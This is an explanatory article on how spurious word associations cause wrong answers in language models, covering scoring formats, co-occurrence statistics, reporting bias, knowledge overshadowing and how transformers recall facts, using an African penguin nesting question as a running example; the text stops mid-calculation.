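# Spurious Associations in Language Models and the Wrong Answers They Cause

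## What a spurious association is and how a language model picks an answer

Language models learn from text which words tend to appear together, and this causes some of their wrong answers. For example, a model may be asked whether African penguins nest on (A) sea ice or (B) sandy beaches. The right answer is B. *The conservation status and population decline of the African penguin* describes a species that lives only in the waters of southern Africa and breeds in South Africa and Namibia. One colony settled in 1982 on a sheltered beach in Cape Town, far from any sea ice. But much of the writing about penguins is also about ice, so a model that answers based on which words usually appear with "penguin" will pick A.

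An association is a learned tendency for one word or concept to raise the probability of another. The cue is the word, phrase or sentence pattern in the question that triggers the association, here "penguins". The associated option is the one the cue favours, here sea ice. The deciding fact is the fact or condition that makes one option correct, here that this penguin breeds on southern African shores. A distractor is any wrong option.

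In the penguin question, the associated option is the distractor, but changing "African" to "emperor" would make it the right answer, because emperor penguins do breed on sea ice. A model that picks ice just because the question mentions penguins would then answer correctly, and we couldn't tell from its score alone whether it had used the fact about where emperor penguins breed.

### From the next token to a chosen option

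Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In training, its developers run it over an enormous body of text, check at each point how much probability it gave to the token that really followed, and adjust its internal numbers to raise that probability. Very often the best guess about the next word depends on a fact about the world, which is how models come to learn so many facts. The procedure itself only scores guesses about wording, though. If "ice" turns up near "penguin" often enough, raising "ice" after "penguin" pays off on average, including in sentences about a species that never sees any. (Pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance, puts a number on how closely text ties such a pair.)

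The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. If each word below is one token, then

$$P(\text{sea ice} \mid q) = P(\text{sea} \mid q) \times P(\text{ice} \mid q, \text{sea}),$$

where $q$ is the question. With invented numbers, a model might give "sea" 0.10 and then "ice" 0.60, which makes 0.06 for the phrase, and give "sandy beaches" 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02.

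Evaluators turn such probabilities into a multiple-choice answer in two main ways. In cloze scoring, the evaluator gives the model "African penguins nest on" without listing the options, computes the probability of each option as a continuation, and records the more probable one, so the invented model above answers "sea ice". In lettered scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question with all its options and checks whether "A" or "B" is the more probable next token.

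Comparing answer options by their cloze scores requires a correction, because a long or rare phrase gets a low probability whatever the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes two usual corrections. One takes the $n$th root of the probability of an $n$-token option, which removes the penalty for length. The other divides the option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 35.0% with raw probabilities, 46.8% with the length correction and 57.4% with the division.

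Neither correction does much about a spurious association. The length correction doesn't change the penguin example, since both options have two tokens. The division removes any advantage "sea ice" has from being a common phrase, but it keeps the increase in probability that comes from the question, and the word "penguins" causes part of that increase.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identifies another weakness of cloze scoring, which is that different wordings of the same idea split its probability. A model might give beaches a high total probability but divide it among "the beach", "beaches", "the shore" and "coastal sand", so that the exact string "sandy beaches" scores below "sea ice". The paper's remedy reweighs each option by how likely it was beforehand in that kind of task, which is similar to the division above. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer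 Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when this splitting can be ruled out as the cause of a wrong answer. If the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, regrouping synonyms cannot change the winner. In the invented example, the gap is 0.04 and the outside strings hold 0.92, so splitting could well be the cause. If the model had instead given "sea ice" 0.55 and "sandy beaches" 0.25, splitting could not be the cause, because the gap of 0.30 would be larger than the 0.20 left for everything else.

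Lettered scoring avoids the competition between wordings, takes one run of the model instead of one or two per option, and lets the model compare the options directly. But it requires a different skill, which Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding: the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it. GPT-3 was poor at this. On a question whose options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", in that order, it gave the highest probability to "A". It still did so when the researchers moved French beans to first place and pizza to last. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on program code, changed its answers far less when the options were reordered. With letters, its OpenBookQA score rose to 83.0%, against 41.4% for GPT-3.

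Newer models are better at matching letters to answers, but their scores still depend on the format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families in both formats. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the models averaged 69.4% with letters and 39.7% with cloze scoring. They also did better with letters on the science questions in the ARC benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they did better with cloze scoring, averaging 70.8% compared with 34.4% with letters. Lee, Jung and colleagues suspect that cloze scoring works well on HellaSwag because the models were trained to continue text, whereas a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense unless the options are shown. That seems right to me, though they did not test it separately.

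The choice of scoring format can change a study's conclusions. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 questions before and after compressing it to 4-bit numbers. After compression, accuracy rose by 9.8 points under one form of cloze scoring and fell by 13.6 points under lettered scoring. All their models were very small, so the size of the effect may differ in large ones, but published scores for larger models also mix the two formats, as the tables in *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, show. Chat systems complicate scoring further because they usually write out an answer. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's most probable letter disagreed with the answer it went on to write.

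### Four causes of the same wrong answer

If the scoring is sound and the model still picks "sea ice", that choice has four possible causes, all of which produce the same recorded answer.

The model may lack the fact. If its training text held little about African penguins, it may have no usable information on where they breed, and ice is then a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar penguin. More knowledge would correct this error. An evaluator can check whether the fact is missing by asking the model separately where the species breeds.

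If the model replies "South Africa and Namibia" to that separate question and still picks sea ice in the multiple-choice version, a missing fact no longer explains the error, and the most likely cause is an association that outweighs the fact. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the input itself contains the deciding fact. From the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", a model may extract the relation "founder" between Gates and Microsoft, although the sentence only describes a visit. The survey distinguishes such tendencies, which a model acquires in training, from patterns it picks up from worked examples in the prompt. The penguin error is of the first kind, since its prompt contains no examples.

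A preference for a letter or a position can produce the same answer without any association between penguins and ice. In the question as printed, sea ice is option A, so a model that favours "A" gives the same answer as one that associates penguins with ice. If the options are swapped, the first model answers "sandy beaches" and the second still answers "sea ice", which is now B. For longer lists, Robinson and colleagues present a question with its options in every possible order and compute the share of orders that yield the model's most frequent answer. A share near 100% means that order hardly affects the answer, but a model with a strong spurious association could also score very well on this measure while answering wrongly.

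Finally, the question itself may be faulty. African penguins also nest on arid, rocky islands off Namibia. If the question included "(C) rocky islands", it would have two defensible answers, and an answer key that accepted only B would count a correct choice as an error. Even the two-option version is slightly imprecise, because "sandy beaches" describes some colonies better than others, though it is still a far better answer than sea ice.

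These causes can also act together. An association presumably overrides a half-learned fact more easily than a well-learned one, and a slight bias towards "A" can decide the answer when two options are nearly tied. So a single wrong answer is weak evidence for any one cause.

### What makes an association spurious

The example of an animal paired with its usual surroundings comes from research on image classifiers. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture, but tagged a cow on a beach with "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no cow. Those photographs were illustrations. The paper's measurements came from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, where a classifier's error rate rose from 19% at the camera locations in its training data to 41% at new ones. In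 *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made the cow a standard example of a shortcut, their term for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A classifier can detect cows by detecting grass only as long as the cows are on grass. Models that take in both images and text still have the problem. In *Seeing What's Not There*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini recognised everyday objects 87.6% of the time in their usual surroundings and 69.7% of the time without them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on questions picked from GPT-4o's errors, and none scored above the 40.7% expected from guessing.

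Grass is plainly not part of a cow. With words it is harder to say which correlations are illegitimate, and researchers disagree about it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the right label. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Even "amazing" in a film review should not predict the label by itself, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They grant that "amazing" is associated with praise, and that a system built only to sort reviews may as well use it. They worry about a model getting credit for understanding language when it has learned word frequencies.

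They also show why such correlations are hard to keep out of a dataset. Imagine that a person writing examples discards a fraction $r$ of those in which a given word appears with the "wrong" label. The probability of the other label, given the word, then rises from one half to

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

Discarding half of them raises the figure to about 0.67. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not lower the figure.

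Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, then in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. That correlation is also more likely to break when the model is used on reviews by people with other tastes. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein shows that every word becomes uninformative only when topics, negations and adjectives are exactly balanced, which they almost never will be in real text. He concludes that because nearly every word correlates with something, the dangerous correlations cannot be identified from statistics without knowledge of the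 task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish features a model should ignore from those it needs. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when something else replaces the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it produces the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient. A model will fail if it ignores "not" or if it answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary features of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

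"Penguins" in the nesting question is much more like "not" than like the director's name. The word is necessary, because neither option would be correct if "camels" replaced it. It is not sufficient, because the answer also depends on "African". Learning to disregard "penguins" would not help a model, which has to combine the two words and retrieve what is true of that species. The causal accounts are more useful here than the rule that no word may predict anything. That rule is a reasonable requirement for people who build tests, but it doesn't identify which of a model's many word correlations produced a particular mistake.

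A spurious association is one that predicts well in training text but does not determine the answer to the question being asked. A shortcut is a rule that answers by using such an association instead of the fact or reasoning that would determine the answer. The same association can be spurious for one question and valid for another. The association between "penguin" and "ice" is valid when a quiz asks which word people most often connect with penguins, but spurious when the question is where African penguins nest. It would also be spurious if the question were about where emperor penguins nest, even if the model answered correctly.

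## How words that appear together become associated

A language model keeps no tally of which words share a page, but training has much the same effect as one. For two words $x$ and $y$, the formula for pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

$P(x)$ is the share of passages that contain $x$, and $P(x, y)$ is the share that contain both words. For two unrelated words, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the PMI is 0. Each additional point means that the pair's frequency relative to chance doubles.

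In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 passages, "ice" and "beach" each occur in 20,000. "Penguin" occurs in 1,000 passages, so it would be expected to share 20 with each word by chance. It actually shares 400 with "ice", which is 20 times the number expected ($\log_2 20 = 4.32$). "African penguin" occurs in only 20 passages, so it would be expected to share 0.4 with each word.

| Cue (invented counts) | Passages | Shared with "ice" | PMI with "ice" | Shared with "beach" | PMI with "beach" |
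|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "penguin" | 1,000 | 400 | 4.32 | 40 | 1.00 |
| "African penguin" | 20 | 1 | 1.32 | 16 | 5.32 |

The word "penguin" is common in the corpus and appears more often with ice than with the beach, while the whole phrase is rare and appears more often with the beach. Both rows describe the corpus correctly, but a model that learned to use the whole phrase would answer the nesting question correctly, and one that learned to use "penguin" alone would get it wrong.

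The second row is also much less stable. If one more of the 20 "African penguin" passages mentioned ice, that PMI would rise from 1.32 to 2.32, whereas one more passage with "penguin" and "ice" would change the 4.32 by less than 0.01. PMI also doesn't depend on what a passage claims. A sentence saying that African penguins never see ice adds as much to the count for "ice" as a sentence about Antarctica does.

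### Why prediction rewards the short cue

Since $P(x, y)/P(x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$, PMI is also the logarithm of $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, the factor by which $x$ raises the probability of $y$. In the invented corpus, "penguin" raises the probability of "ice" from 0.02 to 0.40. Training on next-token prediction adjusts conditional probabilities like this one.

The same corpus shows roughly how much each statistic helps a model in training. The training penalty for a word is the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits if the base is 2. If no penguin passage mentions both ice and a beach, then 440 of them mention one or the other, and the model must predict which.

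Before a model has learned anything about penguins, it assigns "ice" and "beach" a probability of one half each, and its loss is 1 bit per passage, or 440 bits in total. Learning that "penguin" appears with "ice" ten times as often as with "beach" reduces the total to about 193 bits, a saving of 247. Learning to treat "African penguin" separately reduces it by another 55, to about 138. A model with enough capacity and training should eventually learn this refinement, but it can do so from only 17 of the 440 passages.

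Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue more generally in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that the training objective encourages a model to use any statistical pattern that predicts the next word, and that networks learn simple patterns such as co-occurrence faster than they learn relations between things. If the simple pattern already predicts the text as well as possible, learning the relation cannot reduce the error further, so training does not push the model to learn it. Their experiments, described below, test this argument.

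### What writers leave out

People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, which makes word counts more misleading to a model. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this distortion reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, and challenged the implicit assumption in much earlier work on extracting knowledge from text that writing reflects how often things happen. In the standard example, which *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats, the word pair "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because everyone breathes and so hardly anyone bothers to mention it.

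Reporting bias also affects how text describes the colours of ordinary objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The paper finds that, in large text collections, writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. On most of the paper's measures, the colours mentioned in text also match the true colours less well for objects with one typical colour.

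People who depend on language for such facts can have similar gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals were consistent with the inadequate colour information in sighted people's speech and writing.

People's word associations depend less than a model's on what gets written down. In the Small World of Words project, more than 90,000 participants gave the first words that came to mind for about 12,000 cue words. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021) found that these answers captured a good deal of everyday knowledge, such as the direct link between "water" and "garden". They also cite earlier evidence that such answers contain information missing from text collections. A model's associations may therefore differ from those of its human readers.

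Two things probably distort the link between penguins and ice in text. Birds that breed on sea ice through an Antarctic winter are striking, so writers are drawn to them. And someone describing a colony near Cape Town has no reason to mention that the ground isn't frozen.

### Real counts behind wrong answers

The penguin corpus is invented, and for most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count how often words appear together in the real training text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by studying GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models trained on a public 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The largest had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the results are now dated, but few studies have had access to both a model's answers and its training text.

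Kang and Choi took their questions from LAMA-TREx, a set of facts covering 41 relations such as "capital of" and "born in". Each fact became an unfinished sentence ("The capital of Canada is"), and the model passed if its most probable next word was the right one. For each subject and possible answer, they counted how many documents in the Pile contained both.

They also tested a procedure that used no language model and chose the candidate that appeared with the subject in the most documents. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right type for the relation, this procedure got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. Co-occurrence is therefore good evidence about facts most of the time, which is why a model would learn to rely on it. For the same reason, a respectable score on such a test doesn't show that a model has learned more than co-occurrence.

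When GPT-J answered wrongly, it often chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. It answered that Google owns Bell Labs. The correct answer is Nokia, but in the Pile, Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. It also answered that Tim Mitchell was born in London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. Kang and Choi made up the paper's best-known example, a model that names Toronto as Canada's capital, to explain the idea, but later papers repeat it as if a model had really said it.

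In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. This share was higher for facts whose correct answer appeared in fewer of the subject's documents. It was 15% where the correct answer appeared in an average of 72% of those documents, 70% where the average was 9%, and 95% in the lowest group, where the average was about 1%.

Part of that rise would occur even if the model picked wrong answers at random, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, many wrong answers appear with it more often. But random picks would mostly be words that seldom appear with the subject, while GPT-J's answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, even in the lowest group. So the model did tend to answer with words that often appear with the subject, though the 38% can't be taken as the share of errors caused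 by co-occurrence.

After fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples) on the facts themselves, all but the smallest model could reproduce most of the facts in their fine-tuning set, but they still did worse on those that were rare in the Pile. Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose subject and answer appeared together most often. The model learned the rare facts in its fine-tuning set better and the frequent ones somewhat less well, but it did no better on rare facts outside that set.

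### Two ways to learn the same fact

Counts like these can't show whether a model that answers correctly has learned a fact or just a pair of words. Zhang, Li and Wu tried to produce the two kinds of learning separately. They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as "the capital of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion", and wrote them in two styles. The narrative style states each fact outright in ten different wordings, so the country and its capital always appear together. The referencing style conveys the fact through a temporary label. With real names, such a passage would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. Paris appears no more often than London in this passage, and to predict the last word, a model has to work out which city the label refers to.

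The researchers fine-tuned models on either narrative or referencing text, then measured two ratios. The first is the probability of the right city, Copperton, after "The capital city of Andoria is" divided by the probability of another city. The second is the probability of Copperton after "is" divided by its probability after "is not". Both ratios should be high if a model has learned the fact. Models trained on narrative text had a high first ratio, but their second was close to 1, meaning they gave Copperton about the same probability after "is" and "is not". Models trained on referencing text had high values for both.

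The difference showed up when the questions became less direct. "Two-step" questions, such as "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?", require the model to combine two facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
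| LLaMA 3 70B | narrative | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | referencing | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B | referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

In the narrative rows, the same model answers every direct question correctly but misses about half of the multiple-choice versions. A person who knew the fact would have no trouble picking it from a list of options, but this is a new task for a model that has only learned to continue "Copperton is famous for its" with "lion".

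Part of the gap may have another explanation. Referencing text lists several cities and requires the model to pick one using an intermediate clue, which resembles both the multiple-choice and the two-step questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at that kind of problem. Such practice wouldn't explain the negation result as easily, since neither style of text was built around denials.

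Zhang, Li and Wu undid the fine-tuning one layer at a time to find which layers held each kind of learning. A layer is one of the successive stages through which the network processes its input. After fine-tuning on narrative text, a model's direct answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, and resetting those layers did not affect tasks that needed reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy always depended on the lowest third of the layers, those nearest the input. After fine-tuning on referencing text, direct answers depended on the lowest third too.

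Their training remedy, "active forgetting", follows from this. They fine-tune a model on narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and fine-tune it again on the same text. The reset removes most of what the model learned from co-occurrence, so it makes errors again, and correcting them gives the lower layers another opportunity to learn the fact. Multiple-choice accuracy on the invented facts rose from 58.2% to 71.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 67.3% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

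The gain was smaller on real material. With facts recently added to Wikipedia, the smaller model's score on questions that needed several facts rose from 61.3% to 66.2%. Rewriting those facts in the referencing style worked better, reaching 74.6%, but it requires identifying the facts first and would be hard to do for ordinary prose.

One control experiment complicates the division between layers. When the researchers allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change from the start, the smaller model's multiple-choice accuracy fell to 51.2%, below ordinary fine-tuning. They think the lower layers then learned the co-occurrences themselves. If so, the division resulted from one particular training procedure, not from anything about the lower layers that makes them store facts. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show how the two kinds of learning divide when a model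 learns from scratch.

### When a common case hides a rarer one

The African penguin differs from Copperton in one important way, which is that it has a more famous relative. A separate team led by Yuji Zhang has studied errors of this type under the name knowledge overshadowing. In their first paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, define it for a prompt with two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Overshadowing occurs when

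$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A),$$

so that the model answers as if $B$ were not there. In the nesting question, $A$ is "penguins nest on" and $B$ is "African".

The researchers first looked for these associations in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training text had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, though the count must have missed some. When they asked for outstanding black scientists, the model named white and Asian ones. The corresponding counts were 120,650 and 15,204. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

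The team fine-tuned five models on invented facts with a controlled imbalance. In the questions about places, for instance, "Dubai" might be the answer for many event descriptions and "Istanbul" for only one. The team measured error by dividing the rate at which a model wrongly gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it correctly gave that answer to other questions. For Llama-2-7B, on questions about when an event happened, this ratio was 45.7% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 70.5% at 100 to 1. On questions with a negation, the same model's ratio rose from 72.7% to 83.0%. All the training statements counted as true for the purposes of the experiment, so false training data can't account for the errors.

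The sequel turns this into a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, which allowed them to set every frequency exactly. With $R$ for the relative error rate and $P$ for the number of common statements per rare one, they report

$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to the error rate. Going from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1 does as much harm as going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1. In the invented penguin corpus, 400 passages pair "penguin" with "ice" and 16 pair "African penguin" with "beach", an imbalance of 25 to 1.

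Two similar formulas cover model size and what the paper calls relative length. Relative length is the total number of tokens in the shared wording and the distinguishing words, divided by the number in the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is the word that should rule out the country's leader, and the relative length is 7. The longer the rest of the question, the more easily a model overlooks the distinguishing words. When a short question put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. It answered 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead".

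The team fitted the formulas on the random strings and used them to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%. That is a good result for formulas fitted on meaningless text. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit while an error rate normally can't exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments, two models had already reached 100% on random strings at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The natural-language results in that paper also deviate slightly from a straight line. A line through the two time-question results above for Llama-2-7B would predict an error rate of about 56% at an imbalance of 25 to 1, but the measured rate was 50.4%.

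The papers explain overshadowing as over-generalisation, in which a model extends the common pattern to cases it should treat as exceptions. To support this, they derive a mathematical limit on a model's error for the common statements, which tightens as those statements become more numerous. The limit fits the explanation, but it doesn't imply anything about errors on the rare statements without a further assumption.

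The definition also suggests a way to catch the error. If hiding the word "African" barely changes the model's probabilities, the model was ignoring it. The 2025 paper's method, CoDA, hides words one at a time to find the neglected one and then scores each possible next token by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question with the word hidden}).$$

This has the same form as PMI, with the hidden word as the cue. Suppose a model gives "ice" a probability of 0.30 and "beach" 0.20 for African penguins, and 0.40 and 0.04 for penguins in general. It would answer "ice". But "African" lowers the probability of "ice" by a quarter and multiplies that of "beach" by five, so "beach" has the higher corrected score.

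On the team's own time questions, the correction raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%. Accuracy changed little on general tests, rising from 55.4% to 56.5% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and falling from 42.7% to 41.2% on the broad exam collection MMLU. So either few of the errors on those tests come from overshadowing, or the correction introduces about as many errors as it fixes.

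### Whether larger models do better

The studies disagree about model size, partly because they measure different things. The most encouraging result comes from *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which asked models for the typical colours of objects. The large models PaLM and GPT-3 did significantly better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgments. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* takes the opposite view for models that combine images and text. It looks instead at whether people who write image descriptions need explicit instructions to include what they would otherwise leave out.

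In Kang and Choi's tests without fine-tuning, larger models recalled more facts, but facts with low co-occurrence were harder to recall at every size. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using counts from the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unpublished training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) likewise found that scaling mainly improved recall of popular facts and did little for obscure ones. Letting the model look things up helped considerably with the obscure facts.

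Larger size didn't prevent co-occurrence learning in Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments either. After training on narrative text, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored lower on multiple choice than the 8-billion one, though the comparison isn't exact because the researchers fine-tuned the larger model with a method that changes fewer parameters. On the Wikipedia facts, the larger model did better on questions needing several facts, with 77.9% against 61.3%, but it had also started from a higher score.

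Only the overshadowing papers report that larger models do worse, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of imbalance. The 2024 comparisons on natural-language questions use models from different families, which differ in much more than size. In tests of the Pythia family on random strings, the average error rate rose from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, with almost no change among the sizes in between. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model made more errors than the largest.

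A larger model could well make fewer mistakes overall without handling a given imbalance any better. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which includes more passages about African penguins on beaches and gives the models a better chance of learning the fact at all. But if the added text has the same mix, the number of passages about penguins on ice grows at the same rate, and the ratio in the overshadowing law stays the same.

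## How the association competes with the fact inside the network

A model can learn to associate penguins with ice and also learn that African penguins nest on beaches. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which score possible next words largely by adding up contributions from many parts of the network. Each part can raise or lower a word's score, and the word with the highest total becomes the most probable. The association can raise the score of "ice" while the fact raises the score of "beaches", so a model that has learned the fact may still answer "ice".

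### From words to scores

A transformer represents each token of the question as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers. Each layer has two parts, which researchers also call layers.

Attention layers move information between words. For each position in the text, an attention layer assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information. Several units called heads do this in parallel, so one head can read from "African" while another reads from "nest".

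Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, transforming the vector there with many learned weights and adding the result to it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these layers as the main place where models recall facts, because their fixed weights can link one concept directly to others.

If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

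$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention layer adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds.

In the final step, the model compares the last position's vector, $h$, with a fixed vector $v_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary. The score of the word is the dot product of the two, and the model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

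$$s_w = v_w \cdot h, \qquad P(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_u}}.$$

Since $h$ is a sum of everything the layers have added, each score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each head or feed-forward layer directly adds to the score of "ice" or "beach".

### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" expresses the relation. The experiments used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

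The early feed-forward layers first add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last word. To see what this vector contains, the researchers applied the model's final step to it and looked at the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "comics" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention layers instead reduced it by less than 30%.

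Information about the relation then reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use this information to pick the answer out of the subject's vector. Blocking the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the rest of the sentence reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

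The switching-off and blocking experiments are causal interventions, because the researchers changed the network and saw the answer change. Converting a vector into words only describes what the vector seems to contain, and Geva and colleagues warn that the conversion is approximate, especially in early layers.

The early enrichment doesn't separate facts from associations. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The Wikipedia measure doesn't distinguish them either, since it counts any uncommon word from a passage about the subject. In the nesting question, the vector at "penguins" would presumably contain "ice" without any input from "nest on", because each position can only use information from itself and earlier positions. "African" comes before "penguins", so attention can add its information to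 that vector, but the model must also have learned what the two words together imply.

### Adding up the contributions

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined how much each contribution matters. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a small handwritten set of facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words.

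Some attention heads read mostly from the subject. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", these heads can raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read mostly from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. "Italy" gets the highest total score because both the subject and the relation support it, even though most of these components could not produce the right answer alone.

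Subject heads often raise the scores of words that have nothing to do with the question. For example, one raises "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This usually does little harm, because "country" does not raise the score of "basketball" too. But in the nesting question, a bird could nest on either ice or a beach, so "nest on" would raise both and could not correct the association.

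In an invented example, suppose that "ice" and "beach" are the only possible answers and that the model's parts add these amounts to their scores:

| Source of the contribution | "ice" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| "penguin" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "African penguin" | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The probability of "ice" is then

$$\frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{3.0} + e^{2.5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62,$$

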